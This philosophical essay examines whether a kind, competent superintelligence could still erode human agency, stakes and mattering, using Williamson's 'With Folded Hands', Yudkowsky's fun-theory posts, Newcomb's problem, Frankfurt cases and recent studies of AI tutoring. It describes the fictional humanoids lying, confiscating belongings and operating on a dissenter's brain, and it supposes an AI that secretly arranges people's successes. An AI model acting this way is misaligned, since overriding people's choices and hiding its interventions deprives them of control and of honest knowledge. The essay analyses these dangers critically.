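# Benevolent superintelligence and the loss of human agency and mattering

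## What the worry is and the terms it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that an AI could treat people well in every ordinary respect and still take something important from them. People might no longer run their own lives, have anything real to win or lose, or be of use to anybody. This worry arises only if the AI is assumed to be kind and competent, unlike the more familiar fear that a powerful AI would hurt people through malice, error or indifference. Science fiction writers raised the worry about a kind AI long before Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, took it up in a series of blog posts that began in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a book about it, *Deep Utopia*.

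In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds a new shop where small black robots greet him by name. The sign in the window reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." These robots, the humanoids, are all controlled by a single brain on a distant planet, and they offer to serve people who hand over their property. Underhill replies that he would rather run his own business and support his own family. A humanoid tells him that the Prime Directive, the rule on the sign, makes this impossible, and that "Human enterprise is no longer necessary." Before anyone uses force, one of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he need not work any more, and then the bank stops lending.

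The second half of the story, which Robert Silverberg later reprinted in the anthology *Men and Machines*, follows the family as the service spreads through the house. Only a humanoid can now open the windows or work the bath taps, since a human might fall or drown. The humanoids confiscate Underhill's tools and his son's football and skates. His wife Aurora loses her cooking and needlework, then her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations, and finally her sweets, because even slight overweight shortens life. Their daughter Gay, who has always dreamed of being a great musician, gives up the violin, though nobody has forbidden it. She tells her father "It just isn't any use," because the humanoids are her teachers now and she could never be as good as they are, however hard she tried.

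The family's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the man who invented the humanoids, and he builds a weapon to destroy the central brain. The humanoids have known about it and let him finish because they want the technology. One of them explains that their instruction to respect his freedom ranks below the Prime Directive. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of making them. Underhill is terrified and assures the machine driving him home that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. He sits with his hands folded on his knees, with nothing left to do.

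In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) points out that the instructions Williamson's humanoids follow, shown on the sign in the window, make the same basic points as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under those laws, a robot must keep humans from harm and must obey them unless obedience would let harm happen. This similarity makes it harder to dismiss the humanoids as badly designed, even though they lie, operate on dissenters, and consider wooden building blocks too dangerous for a grown man. Asimov thought such robots could make life better, while Williamson saw a danger in their eagerness to help. Stoddard reads both men as writing about government. On this reading, the humanoids stand for a socialist state that takes over every private business, and Williamson's subject is the loss of free choice.

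That explains the locked windows and the missing tools, but not the violin. Suppose the humanoids were repaired so that they never lied, never operated on anyone against their will, never confiscated anything, and left when told to. Gay could play all day, but her teachers would still outplay her for the rest of her life. Underhill could keep his shop open, but his customers would still want the better robots. So the question is what can go wrong when the AI is kind, competent and lets people refuse its help.

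### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would outperform people at diagnosing illnesses, drafting contracts and planning a railway by as much as a pocket calculator outperforms accountants at long division. No such system exists yet, but the prospect is no longer remote. AI systems now do programming and mathematical research that only trained specialists could do a few years ago, and some forecasters and laboratory founders expect machines to match or surpass human experts in every field within a few years.

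A *benevolent AI* aims at what is good for people and succeeds, like a good family doctor who wants patients to recover and knows how to treat them. A friend who affectionately talks someone into a ruinous investment is not benevolent in this sense, because good intentions are not enough. The humanoids fit the definition poorly, since they seem to count only safety and contentment as good.

One objection to this definition is that if having a hand in one's own life is part of what is good for people, an AI that deprived them of it would not be benevolent, and the worry would vanish by definition. But the worry may remain, because there may be some goods that nobody else can give us. A parent who buys a child a bicycle, for example, cannot also give the child the achievement of having saved up for it, and the gift removes the child's reason to save. If enough of what makes a life good is like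 this, even an AI that fully understood the problem might have trouble solving it by helping more.

*Agency* is the ability to form aims, act on them and thereby change what happens. Early in the story, Underhill wants to fix the sagging screen on the kitchen door, so he fetches a hammer and nails and mends it. His action changes what happens because the screen would have gone on sagging if he had left it alone. Philosophers call this relation *counterfactual dependence*, meaning that the outcome would have been different had the choice been different.

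*Stakes* are what a person will really gain or lose depending on what they do. A final exam has stakes that a practice paper with the same questions mostly lacks.

*Mattering* is being significant to others or to the world, which includes being noticed, cared about and needed. A grandmother matters to her grandchildren if they look forward to her visits. If they also rely on her to collect them from school, they need her. She can still matter to them if they stop needing her, and a capable AI could take over the school run far more easily than it could replace her as their grandmother.

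*Paternalism* means overriding or discounting a person's judgment about their own affairs, for their own good. A husband who hides his wife's cigarettes is being paternalistic. If he shows her an article about lung disease and leaves the cigarettes where they are, he is not, because the decision is still hers. The humanoids are being paternalistic when they take away Aurora's sweets, and in nearly everything else they do.

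### Fun theory and what it means by "fun"

*Fun theory* is Yudkowsky's name for his inquiry into what would make a life worth living once suffering and scarcity are gone. He sketched it in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a list of questions such as whether eternal life would be boring and whether people with enhanced minds would need artificial danger to enjoy themselves. He replaced this sketch with posts from December 2008 and January 2009. *Fun Theory*, the page that gathers them, describes the result as a concrete theory of "transhuman values", meaning the values of people whose abilities have grown well beyond the present human range.

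The forum LessWrong, which hosts the posts, has a reference entry also called *Fun Theory*. Its central questions are how much fun there is in the universe, whether people will ever run out of it, and whether they could be having more. These questions are partly practical. George Orwell complained that writers could not describe a heaven or a utopia where an ordinary person would want to live. If nobody can imagine such a future, people may lose the will to work towards one, and opponents of life extension already use the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument. Yudkowsky also saw fun theory as a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. Someone might defend hardship by saying that people need freedom, responsibility and self-reliance. Fun theory is an attempt to work out what a world designed for those things would look like, and the existing world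 plainly does not fit that description.

The entry's main substantive claim is that a good life has many ingredients, such as love, learning, beauty, pleasure and challenge, and that a future that maximized one at the expense of the rest would be bad. The standard example is *wireheading*, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, which would produce bliss while it lasted but nothing else.

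Yudkowsky's digest of the posts, *31 Laws of Fun*, opens by advising anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while, rather than dwell on the moment of hearing the good news. "You will never have to work again" sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant but may be much less fun two months later. Aurora's experience with the humanoids follows this course. At first she is full of praise for them, when they do the housework and leave her plenty of time for cards, but later Underhill finds her in tears.

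Aurora knows that she is unhappy. People who feel fine raise harder questions, and in their case the word "fun" is misleading. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argued that people may have preferences about the world as well as about their own states of mind. One of its examples was "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". Another was wanting a love affair with a conscious being, not with a puppet that one has been fooled into thinking is conscious. An AI that only made people believe they had these things would fulfil neither wish, however convincing the deception.

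The philosopher Toby Ord challenged this in the comments. He asked whether Yudkowsky meant that a person could have different amounts of fun in two situations while in the same brain state. If so, Ord said, this was not what most people call fun, which is a property of experiences. Yudkowsky agreed that the amounts could differ. He was using "fun" to talk about value and *eudaimonia*, the Greek philosophers' term for living well, so two people in the same brain state could have different amounts of it if one loved a real person and the other a puppet. He said he was offering a moral theory of what *should* be fun, and that anyone with a moral theory based only on brain states would have to endorse wireheading.

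Ord said that this made more sense, but he found "fun theory" an odd name for a theory of the good life in which ordinary fun was not what mattered. He also thought the phrase "what should be fun" was wrong, because there is no moral requirement that certain things be enjoyable. He suggested that Yudkowsky must mean that certain conditions are bad even for a person who enjoys them, or perhaps that what is good for people mostly matches what they find fun, with several key exceptions. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant exactly what he wrote, because once people can modify themselves, they can choose what they enjoy, and it then makes sense to ask which things they ought to make enjoyable.

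Ord was right about the vocabulary, and writing "Fun" with a capital F does not help much. Yudkowsky's last reply is still a good one, because it gives "should be fun" a use that the phrase lacks for people who cannot alter their own tastes. Neither settled whether anything besides experience makes a life go better or worse. Another commenter in the thread argued that bad things can happen without our knowing about them, and that having the knowledge erased would not count as a success. Someone else replied that this only showed that success and fun are different, and that it would be clearer to value them separately. Williamson's inventor is a hard case for anyone who thinks only experience counts. After the operation he is healthy, rested and pleased with the humanoids, so by that measure the surgery did him good.

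### Five ways to lose

Yudkowsky's list of laws addresses the worry in separate entries for living by one's own strength, growing stronger over time, making one's own destiny, and not being overshadowed by vastly superior minds such as those in Iain Banks's Culture novels. It helps to divide the worry slightly differently, into five losses, each of which a person can suffer without the other four.

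A person's choices can stop affecting how things turn out. For example, a nurse prepares for weeks for a job interview, unaware that a family friend has already arranged for the hospital to hire her. Nothing she does in the interview affects whether she gets the job, even though she is as skilled as ever, the friend has no authority over her, and once she starts work the nursing is worthwhile and her patients need her.

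Abilities can decay. A man who has followed a satellite navigation system for ten years can no longer find his way across his own city without it. He has lost only a skill. He still decides where to go, and he gets there. His trips have a purpose, his elderly mother depends on him for lifts, and nobody could order him off the road.

Another worry is having a ruler who could overrule everyone, even if he never does. A farmer might live under a mild king who has never interfered with a farm and does not intend to. The farmer plants what he likes, knows his trade, and feeds the village. But he keeps his land only because the king allows it, and if the king changed his mind, the farmer could do nothing about it.

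Effort can lose its point. Suppose a rich man splits logs every morning for a house that has central heating and no fireplace. The firewood has no use, even though the logs split because he swings the axe, he is getting better at it, no one can make him stop, and his children need him for other things.

Finally, a person can stop being needed by anyone, or significant to anyone. Suppose a widower lives alone on a remote smallholding and grows his own food. If he died, nobody would notice for months. He is still strong and capable, and he answers to nobody. He will go hungry if he stops digging, so his effort has a point and his choices have consequences.

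The humanoids inflict all five losses on Underhill's town at once. This makes the story frightening but the argument confusing, because a remedy for one loss can leave the others in place. Driving regularly without the navigation system would restore the driver's sense of direction, but practice would do nothing for the widower. Even if the king swore never to touch the farm, the farmer would be just as dependent on him to keep his word.

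The cases also differ in how much they depend on the disagreement between Ord and Yudkowsky. The nurse may never find out about the arrangement, the driver may never be without his device, and the king may die without having given an order. All three could be content, so anyone who thinks they have lost something must hold that a life can get worse without feeling worse. The man with the axe and the widower are more likely to feel what is missing, as Gay did when she put down the violin, and in their cases we can look at how people in similar positions fare.

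## When help cuts the link between choices and outcomes

The family friend who arranged the nurse's job had neither the knowledge nor the time to arrange how she got on with the other nurses, coped with night shifts or spent her wages, so those things still depended on her. *Free to Optimize* builds its argument on this limit. Yudkowsky describes living by your own strength as squeezing your own future, which means pushing events towards the outcomes you prefer with some understanding of how your actions bring them about. A helper is another agent who pushes your future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers overlook most of the connections between what you do and what you get, so they leave slack, which is room for your own choices to settle the result. A superintelligence might be able to forecast a child's life and adjust it in fine detail, which even devoted parents cannot do.

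Yudkowsky saw two dangers in such help. One is psychological: people who trust the help may stop trying. The other is that even if everyone kept working as hard as ever, a strong enough helper could ensure the good outcome whatever they did.

### The million-dollar example

Suppose a very powerful AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and does nothing else. You then earn the $999,750, just as you would have without its help. How much of the million is your own work?

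Yudkowsky imagines two speakers answering the question. One adds up the contributions and finds that you made 99.975% of the money and the AI 0.025%. The other argues that if you had done nothing all year, the AI would have foreseen that too and given you the whole million. Since your future contained $1,000,000 either way, this speaker concludes that your attempt to steer it was an illusion.

The sceptic then imagines a different AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn your $999,750 on top, for a total of $1,999,750. Its gift is four thousand times as large, yet the sceptic says it interferes with your life less, because every dollar you earn now raises your total by a dollar.

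Let *e* be what you earn yourself. The AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 leaves you with max(*e*, 1,000,000), the larger of the two numbers. The AI that makes a flat grant of $1,000,000 leaves you with *e* + 1,000,000. A third policy, a low guarantee of at least $50,000 for everyone, leaves you with max(*e*, 50,000).

| Policy | Total if you earn nothing | Total if you earn $999,750 | What your work adds |
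|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up: max(*e*, 1,000,000) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Grant: *e* + 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |
| Low guarantee: max(*e*, 50,000) | $50,000 | $999,750 | $949,750 |

The guarantee has the same form as the top-up, and below its floor it has the same effect. Someone who raises their earnings from $20,000 to $40,000 ends up with $50,000 either way. Above the floor, every extra dollar earned raises a person's income. So the guarantee takes very little control from a high earner, but for a person who could not earn more than $45,000 however hard they worked, it has exactly the same effect as the million-dollar top-up has on you. The effect depends on how high the floor is compared with what a person can earn, and a superintelligence could afford to set the floor higher than anyone could earn.

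The present-day policy most like the grant is an unconditional income, which one of the post's commenters proposed. Everyone would get enough to survive and keep any money they earn on top of it. A benefit that shrinks by a dollar for each dollar earned works like the top-up.

Another commenter defended the bookkeeper's method, arguing that you can find out how much the AI helped you by asking how much you would have made without it. That is the right way to measure help, but you measure control by keeping the AI's policy fixed and varying what *you* do. The top-up AI helps you by only $250 and leaves you no control over the total. The grant helps you far more, and your control stays intact.

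Yudkowsky also considers an AI that gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to finish the year with *exactly* $1,999,750. You work the same hours, receive the same sum and end the year as rich as you would with the generous AI. But if you had earned nothing, this AI would have given you the full $1,999,750, so your work again adds nothing to your final total. The bookkeeper is alarmed and asks how a well-meaning AI can help anyone who objects to the reasoning behind a gift when the gift itself is the same. The sceptic answers that people sometimes care only about results and sometimes also care how the results come about. Someone trying to cure cancer should not mind whether they or the AI cures it, but a gift of money cannot satisfy someone's wish to make their own way in the world.

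A commenter put this more plainly, saying that you need only care about what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, not about its private reasoning. Someone else suggested checking whether the outcome changes in proportion to the change in your actions, which is roughly what the last column of the table shows. These versions improve on Yudkowsky's because they focus on the AI's conduct rather than its thoughts.

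One commenter suggested that people want this kind of control because nearly every agent that could steer our ancestors was selfish, and those who did not resist would have ended up as slave labour. If so, the dislike of being steered evolved as a defence against exploiters, and a benevolent AI is not an exploiter. But a preference can outlive the danger that produced it and still be worth respecting. Friendship may well have begun as insurance against hunger, yet few people who have enough to eat want to give up their friends.

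### Newcomb's Problem

The bookkeeper has a better reply than the percentages. The AI gave you $250 and then left, so if you had stayed in bed for the rest of the year, you would have had only $250. On this account your total is *e* + 250, which rises with every dollar you earn. The sceptic says your total is max(*e*, 1,000,000). Both are describing the same AI and the same payment, but they disagree about what "if I had slacked off" means.

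The sceptic defends this reading with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of you. You can see $1,000 in the glass box. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday the predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

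Two-boxers argue that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that, so taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off either way. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The predictor made its forecast by studying how you think. If your reasoning were going to lead you to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it, so imagining that you took both should include imagining an empty box.

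The $250 is like the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The bookkeeper reasons like a two-boxer and, because the AI has already paid, keeps the payment fixed when imagining you idle. The sceptic, a self-described one-boxer, changes the forecast to match your idleness, in which case the AI would have paid a million.

Philosophers have not settled which reading is right. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later developed a general theory that favours taking one box. A philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal thinks the theory is wrong, and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why it has received little attention in academic philosophy.

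The worry about a kind AI doesn't depend on Newcomb's Problem. Suppose the AI stays for the year and makes up the difference on 31 December, after it has seen your accounts. A year in bed then brings you a million on anyone's reading, because the AI pays you after your idle year and in response to it. Newcomb's Problem bears only on a helper who pays in advance and never comes back, and an AI that stayed to look after people would not be like that.

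The puzzle does help explain what slack is. Suppose a helper forecasts that you will earn *f* and pays you 1,000,000 − *f* in advance. If you then earn *e*, you end up with 1,000,000 + (*e* − *f*), so you finish above or below a million only by the error in the forecast. A rich uncle might do the same for his nephew, writing one cheque based on school reports and general impressions. If the nephew then took on extra night work that his uncle hadn't foreseen, he would keep every extra dollar. An AI that knew him well enough to foresee the night work would have subtracted those earnings from the payment.

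The AI would not need perfect forecasts to have this effect. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that perfect prediction would be impossible in any world with laws of nature like ours, even if those laws determined everything that happens. Suppose the AI's forecasts miss by a few thousand dollars in either direction, but the errors are unrelated to how hard the nephew works. His total will then vary by chance, and he will still have lost the control he once had over it.

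### Is the future fixed anyway?

Perhaps nobody ever had this kind of control. If physics is deterministic, the state of the world at one time fixes everything that happens later, so your income for the year was settled long before any AI was involved.

Yudkowsky had answered this the year before in *Timeless Control*, arguing that the future is fixed but your decisions are part of what fixes it. If you switch on a lamp at seven in the morning, it lights because you press the switch, and you press the switch because you decided to. Anyone who tried to calculate the state of the lamp from the state of the world at dawn would have to calculate your decision along the way. He suggests that people who find determinism threatening may instead be picturing a "Determinator" that writes down at six that you will decide to switch on the lamp at seven, and *separately* writes down that the lamp will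 be on at two minutes past. In that picture, unlike in real physics, your decision would make no difference, since the lamp would come on without it.

An AI that tops up your bank balance to a million comes close to being a real Determinator for that balance. It chooses the total first, then ensures it whatever you do. So a person can accept determinism and still object to the AI.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a 2025 LessWrong post, starts from similar premises but is more optimistic. It argues that physics already carries out everything you do, yet nobody thinks physics has taken over your decisions. Likewise, an AI that knows what you will do, or even acts on your behalf, need not take them over. An earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, imagines an AI that shows you a formal proof of your next action. You can read the proof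 and do something else, in which case it was never correct. You therefore decide whether such proofs are true, unless you make a habit of obeying them.

Commenters objected that an AI that controls what happens around you can lead you to any decision, even though you do all the deciding. One imagined an AI helping someone find a spouse by hacking a driverless taxi to bump their car just when they and a compatible stranger were both ready to meet someone. The commenter considered this help, a more elaborate version of a friend seating two single people together at dinner.

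The two posts make a good case that a decision can be predictable and still be yours. A forecast that nobody uses takes nothing away from anyone. The problem in the million-dollar example arises between the decision and its result. You decide to work, for your own reasons and without any manipulation, but the AI uses its forecast to cancel the difference your work would have made, so your bank balance no longer depends on your choice.

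One of Yudkowsky's commenters denied even this, writing that the future is "still strongly counterfactually dependent on your actions" because you choose between two quite different lives. You can pursue wealth, in which case the AI gives you a pittance and you earn your riches, or do nothing and live in idleness on the fortune it gives you. The commenter added that if you don't care how you became rich, you can hardly care so much about how the AI decided on its gift.

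This is right about the two lives. You control whether you work and everything that follows from the work itself, including the skills you pick up, the colleagues you meet and the right to say that you earned the money, but not whether you end up rich. Losing the link between choice and outcome is a loss when people wanted the result to come from them, but in many other cases it is a blessing. A mother whose child has meningitis does not want his survival to depend on how well she nurses him, and would be glad of an AI that saved him whatever she did. If she has spent ten years building up a restaurant, she may feel very differently on learning that it would have been full every night regardless of the cooking.

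### Helpers who never have to act

In the cases so far, the AI has paid out something, even if only $250. In another case, you earn $1,000,400, and the AI watches all year but pays nothing, so you never hear of it. If you hadn't worked, you would still have had $1,000,000, so your year's work made you $400 richer. This raises the question of whether help that never arrives can take away your control.

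The best-known discussion of a case like this is Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In its example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will step in with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, or to withhold any praise he deserved, because Black played no part in what he did. A footnote allows the reader to replace Black with a machine.

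Some critics ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that a twitch of Jones's face might reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a dilemma for this answer. If the twitch guarantees the decision, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise. The AI that settles up on 31 December avoids this problem because it can read the accounts and doesn't need to predict anything.

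Frankfurt concedes that it is "in a way up to him whether he acts on his own". That is very close to the commenter's point about earning a fortune or receiving one, and philosophers disagree about how much it matters. Peter van Inwagen held that Jones is responsible for the particular act he performs, which he could have avoided by making Black step in, but not for the general fact that an act of that kind takes place. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, replied that this gives Jones no real control. If Black took over his brain, something different would happen to Jones, but he would not be doing anything different on purpose. You have more control under the top-up than Jones does, because if you choose idleness, nobody takes over your brain. You choose between the commenter's two lives on purpose and live with the choice, so they meet the condition that Fischer says Jones's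 alternative fails to meet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learner, Sally, driving a car with dual controls. She steers right, which is where her instructor wants to go. If she had started to turn any other way, he would have taken over and steered the car right. Philosophers who use this example say that Sally has *guidance control*, because her own steering turns the car, but lacks *regulative control*, because she cannot make the car go anywhere else. Suppose you earn $1,000,400, and an AI would have topped you up to a million if you had earned less. You have guidance control over your wealth and can take credit for the money, but you have almost no regulative control, because you would have been a millionaire even if you had done nothing.

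Some people doubt that you can earn credit for a result that would have happened without you. Van Inwagen held that people are responsible for a consequence only if they could have prevented it. The philosopher William Rowe disagreed. He imagined that a train is heading for a safe stopping place when you throw a switch that sends it down a track where someone has tied up a dog. Unknown to you, another person was ready to throw the switch if you had not. Rowe thinks you killed the dog and are to blame, even though it would have died anyway. He seems right, and the same should apply to good deeds. If you pull a drowning child out of a lake while a lifeguard stands ready to jump in, you have saved the child. You may reasonably feel proud, even though the child would have lived without you.

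So a safety net that is never used can leave a person's credit for her success intact and still take away control over the outcome. How much control she loses depends on how much of the outcome the net guarantees. A trapeze artist with a net below her won't die if she misses the bar, but she still falls and has to climb back up. If an invisible wire instead carried her to the far platform whenever she missed, she would get there whether or not she caught the bar. Even if she never missed and the wire never tightened, she would deserve credit for every catch, but reaching the platform would not have depended on her catches. Most safety nets in ordinary life, such as unemployment pay and hospitals, are much more like the net than the wire.

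Someone may also object to an unused device because of who controls it. One commenter described a machine that would shoot a man if he voted a certain way. He happens to vote the other way and never learns about it, yet whoever set it up has surely committed a crime. This objection is to being under another person's power, and it would apply even if the machine didn't affect how anybody voted.

### Hiding the help

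If people relax when they expect to be rescued, an AI could keep its help secret. It could announce that nobody will step in when things go wrong, and then step in anyway through an unexpected contract or an inheritance from a forgotten aunt. Yudkowsky considers this and remarks that the trick did not work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the American central bank. Investors had come to expect the bank to rescue them whatever it said, but a superintelligence might be much better at deceiving people.

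Yudkowsky rejects secret help even if the lie is never discovered, because it would leave his wish to steer his own life unfulfilled. The formulas support his view. Under a secret top-up, you believe your total is *e*, so you work as though everything depended on your effort, but your actual total is still max(*e*, 1,000,000). Secrecy therefore preserves your motivation without giving you any more control over the total.

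Secret help also damages a person's knowledge of which successes are real, which an open top-up leaves intact. Suppose a novelist writes every morning for thirty years, and an AI that wants her to flourish secretly arranges for each book to sell forty thousand copies. She works hard, improves, and is proud of her readers. If the AI had told her about the arrangement, she would at least have known which of her successes were real. If she ever found out, she would be angry about the thirty years of arranged sales as well as the discovery.

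The AI could avoid lying outright by announcing that it will sometimes rescue people but will never say when. Nobody would then know which of their achievements were their own, and if the AI kept the minimum outcome high enough, their work would still add nothing.

Yudkowsky argues that once people can say firmly that they do not want to be fooled in this way, building an AI that respects the wish is "a mere matter of Friendly AI", his term for making AIs that are good for people. A benevolent AI would presumably respect it, but one commenter on the post admitted that being told the AI had made life easier would take away all his motivation to work. An AI looking after him might not be able to both tell him the truth and keep him working.

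## How reliance on help weakens effort and skill

One commenter expected to stop working if the AI told him it had made his life easier. *Free to Optimize* describes this psychological danger, that people who trust the help may stop trying. Yudkowsky had seen something like this in families where the parents help so much that the children never become strong. A child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund still has plenty to do, but may not have enough reason to do it. He adds that temperament also matters and that some over-helped children turn out fine.

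People face this danger if they believe help will come, even if it never does. A woman who wrongly thinks an AI will replace her lost income may take a year off and end it poor. She can go back to work the next year, but after twenty years away she may no longer be able to do the job.

### From less practice to helplessness

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room, and press buttons for food, music or a hot bath. Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, can barely walk and doesn't want to. Her son Kuno wants to walk and has to train by pacing the platform outside his room. People tend the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", because each knows only his own part and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops odd noises and the bathwater starts to smell, everyone complains for a while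 and then gets used to it. When the Machine finally stops, they die because nobody can mend it or live without it.

Yudkowsky worried about the same buttons in "Living By Your Own Strength", a December 2008 post. His summary of it in *31 Laws of Fun* contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and played their own music, with imagined utopias full of buttons that do "less and less comprehensible things". He would rather ask what people could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build.

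The man who followed his satellite navigation system for ten years shows how reliance on help weakens effort and skill. He used the device because it was quicker than finding his own way, and without practice he forgot the city. Finding his own way then became slow and annoying, which gave him another reason to use the device. He had a good reason each time he switched it on, but now he can't do without it or check its routes. He would notice an obvious error, such as a route into the river, but not if every journey took ten minutes longer than necessary.

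Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this process *enfeeblement* when it happens to a whole civilization. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that people have always had to teach the next generation what they knew, or the knowledge would have died with them. If machines can store the knowledge and use it to run everything, the practical need to teach it disappears, and a generation that never learned it cannot teach the next. Russell compares this to a tragedy of the commons. Years of hard study may seem pointless to any one student when a machine already knows the subject, but if every student reasons this way, humanity loses its independence. He thinks the remedy would have to be cultural rather than technical.

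In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies the argument to an AI that acts in people's interests. Krook expects people to lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and even care for one another. Once the AI makes better decisions than any human, people who decide for themselves get worse results, so Krook thinks it would be illogical for them to keep doing so. But Krook also holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. If that is true, it would be logical to accept worse results to keep it. The best way to reconcile the two claims is to say that each act of delegation takes away almost no autonomy. Neither letting an AI choose tonight's dinner nor letting it choose tomorrow's makes a person dependent on it.

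Forster's ending depends on the Machine breaking down, but a benevolent AI, as defined here, doesn't break down or add ten minutes to anyone's journey. If people could rely on it forever, they would not need most of the skills they lost. An objection to relying on it must therefore be either that Vashti's way of life is bad even while the Machine works, or that people lose some ability they need even when the help is perfect.

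### Taking the help away

Researchers can test the early steps of this decline by giving people an AI and then removing it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments of this kind with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The people who had been given the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

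That comparison exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by asking the chatbot. The rule excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone, but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone on easy problems before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been chance. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from SAT practice materials. After losing the AI, the people who'd had it answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

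Some of the lower scores may reflect missed practice, since the control group in the second experiment had just worked through eleven problems alone, seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Missed practice explains the skipping less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem never find out what they are capable of. However, the participants got the same pay whether they answered correctly, wrongly or not at all, so they had little reason to persist.

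In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this result does not show that hints are harmless. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the control group. Not using the AI cannot have improved their skill, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though the three easy problems at the beginning had not revealed a clear difference.

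A trial in Turkish high schools avoided this difficulty by assigning the type of help at random. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students ordinary GPT-4 for mathematics practice and others a version that guided them through problems instead of solving them. According to Ramirez (2026), ordinary GPT-4 raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and the guided version by 127%, over four ninety-minute sessions. On a later exam without AI, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the control group. Those who had used the guided version scored about the same as the control group, so the guidance prevented the harm, but their gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

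### When tutors do teach

Other trials have found that AI can leave students more capable. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, students in half the classes spent two of their four weekly lessons working in pairs with Gemini, Google's chatbot, on material their teachers had prepared. On a test from an outside firm, these classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages. Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most.

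In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged lecturers to design AI tools for their own courses. They randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term, and followed 7,200 students over three semesters. The tools raised scores in exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. Earlier studies had found that students did worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools, and Li and colleagues think the lecturers' knowledge of their own students explains the better results. Most lecturers also required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. This may well have helped, but the trial was too small to compare the designs.

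A tutor that withholds answers can help only students who talk to it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a two-year study of remedial mathematics sessions in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen year groups used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as the website seems to achieve without AI. The typical student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Chalkbeat, an education news organization, reported that some students tried to persuade the tutor to give them the answers.

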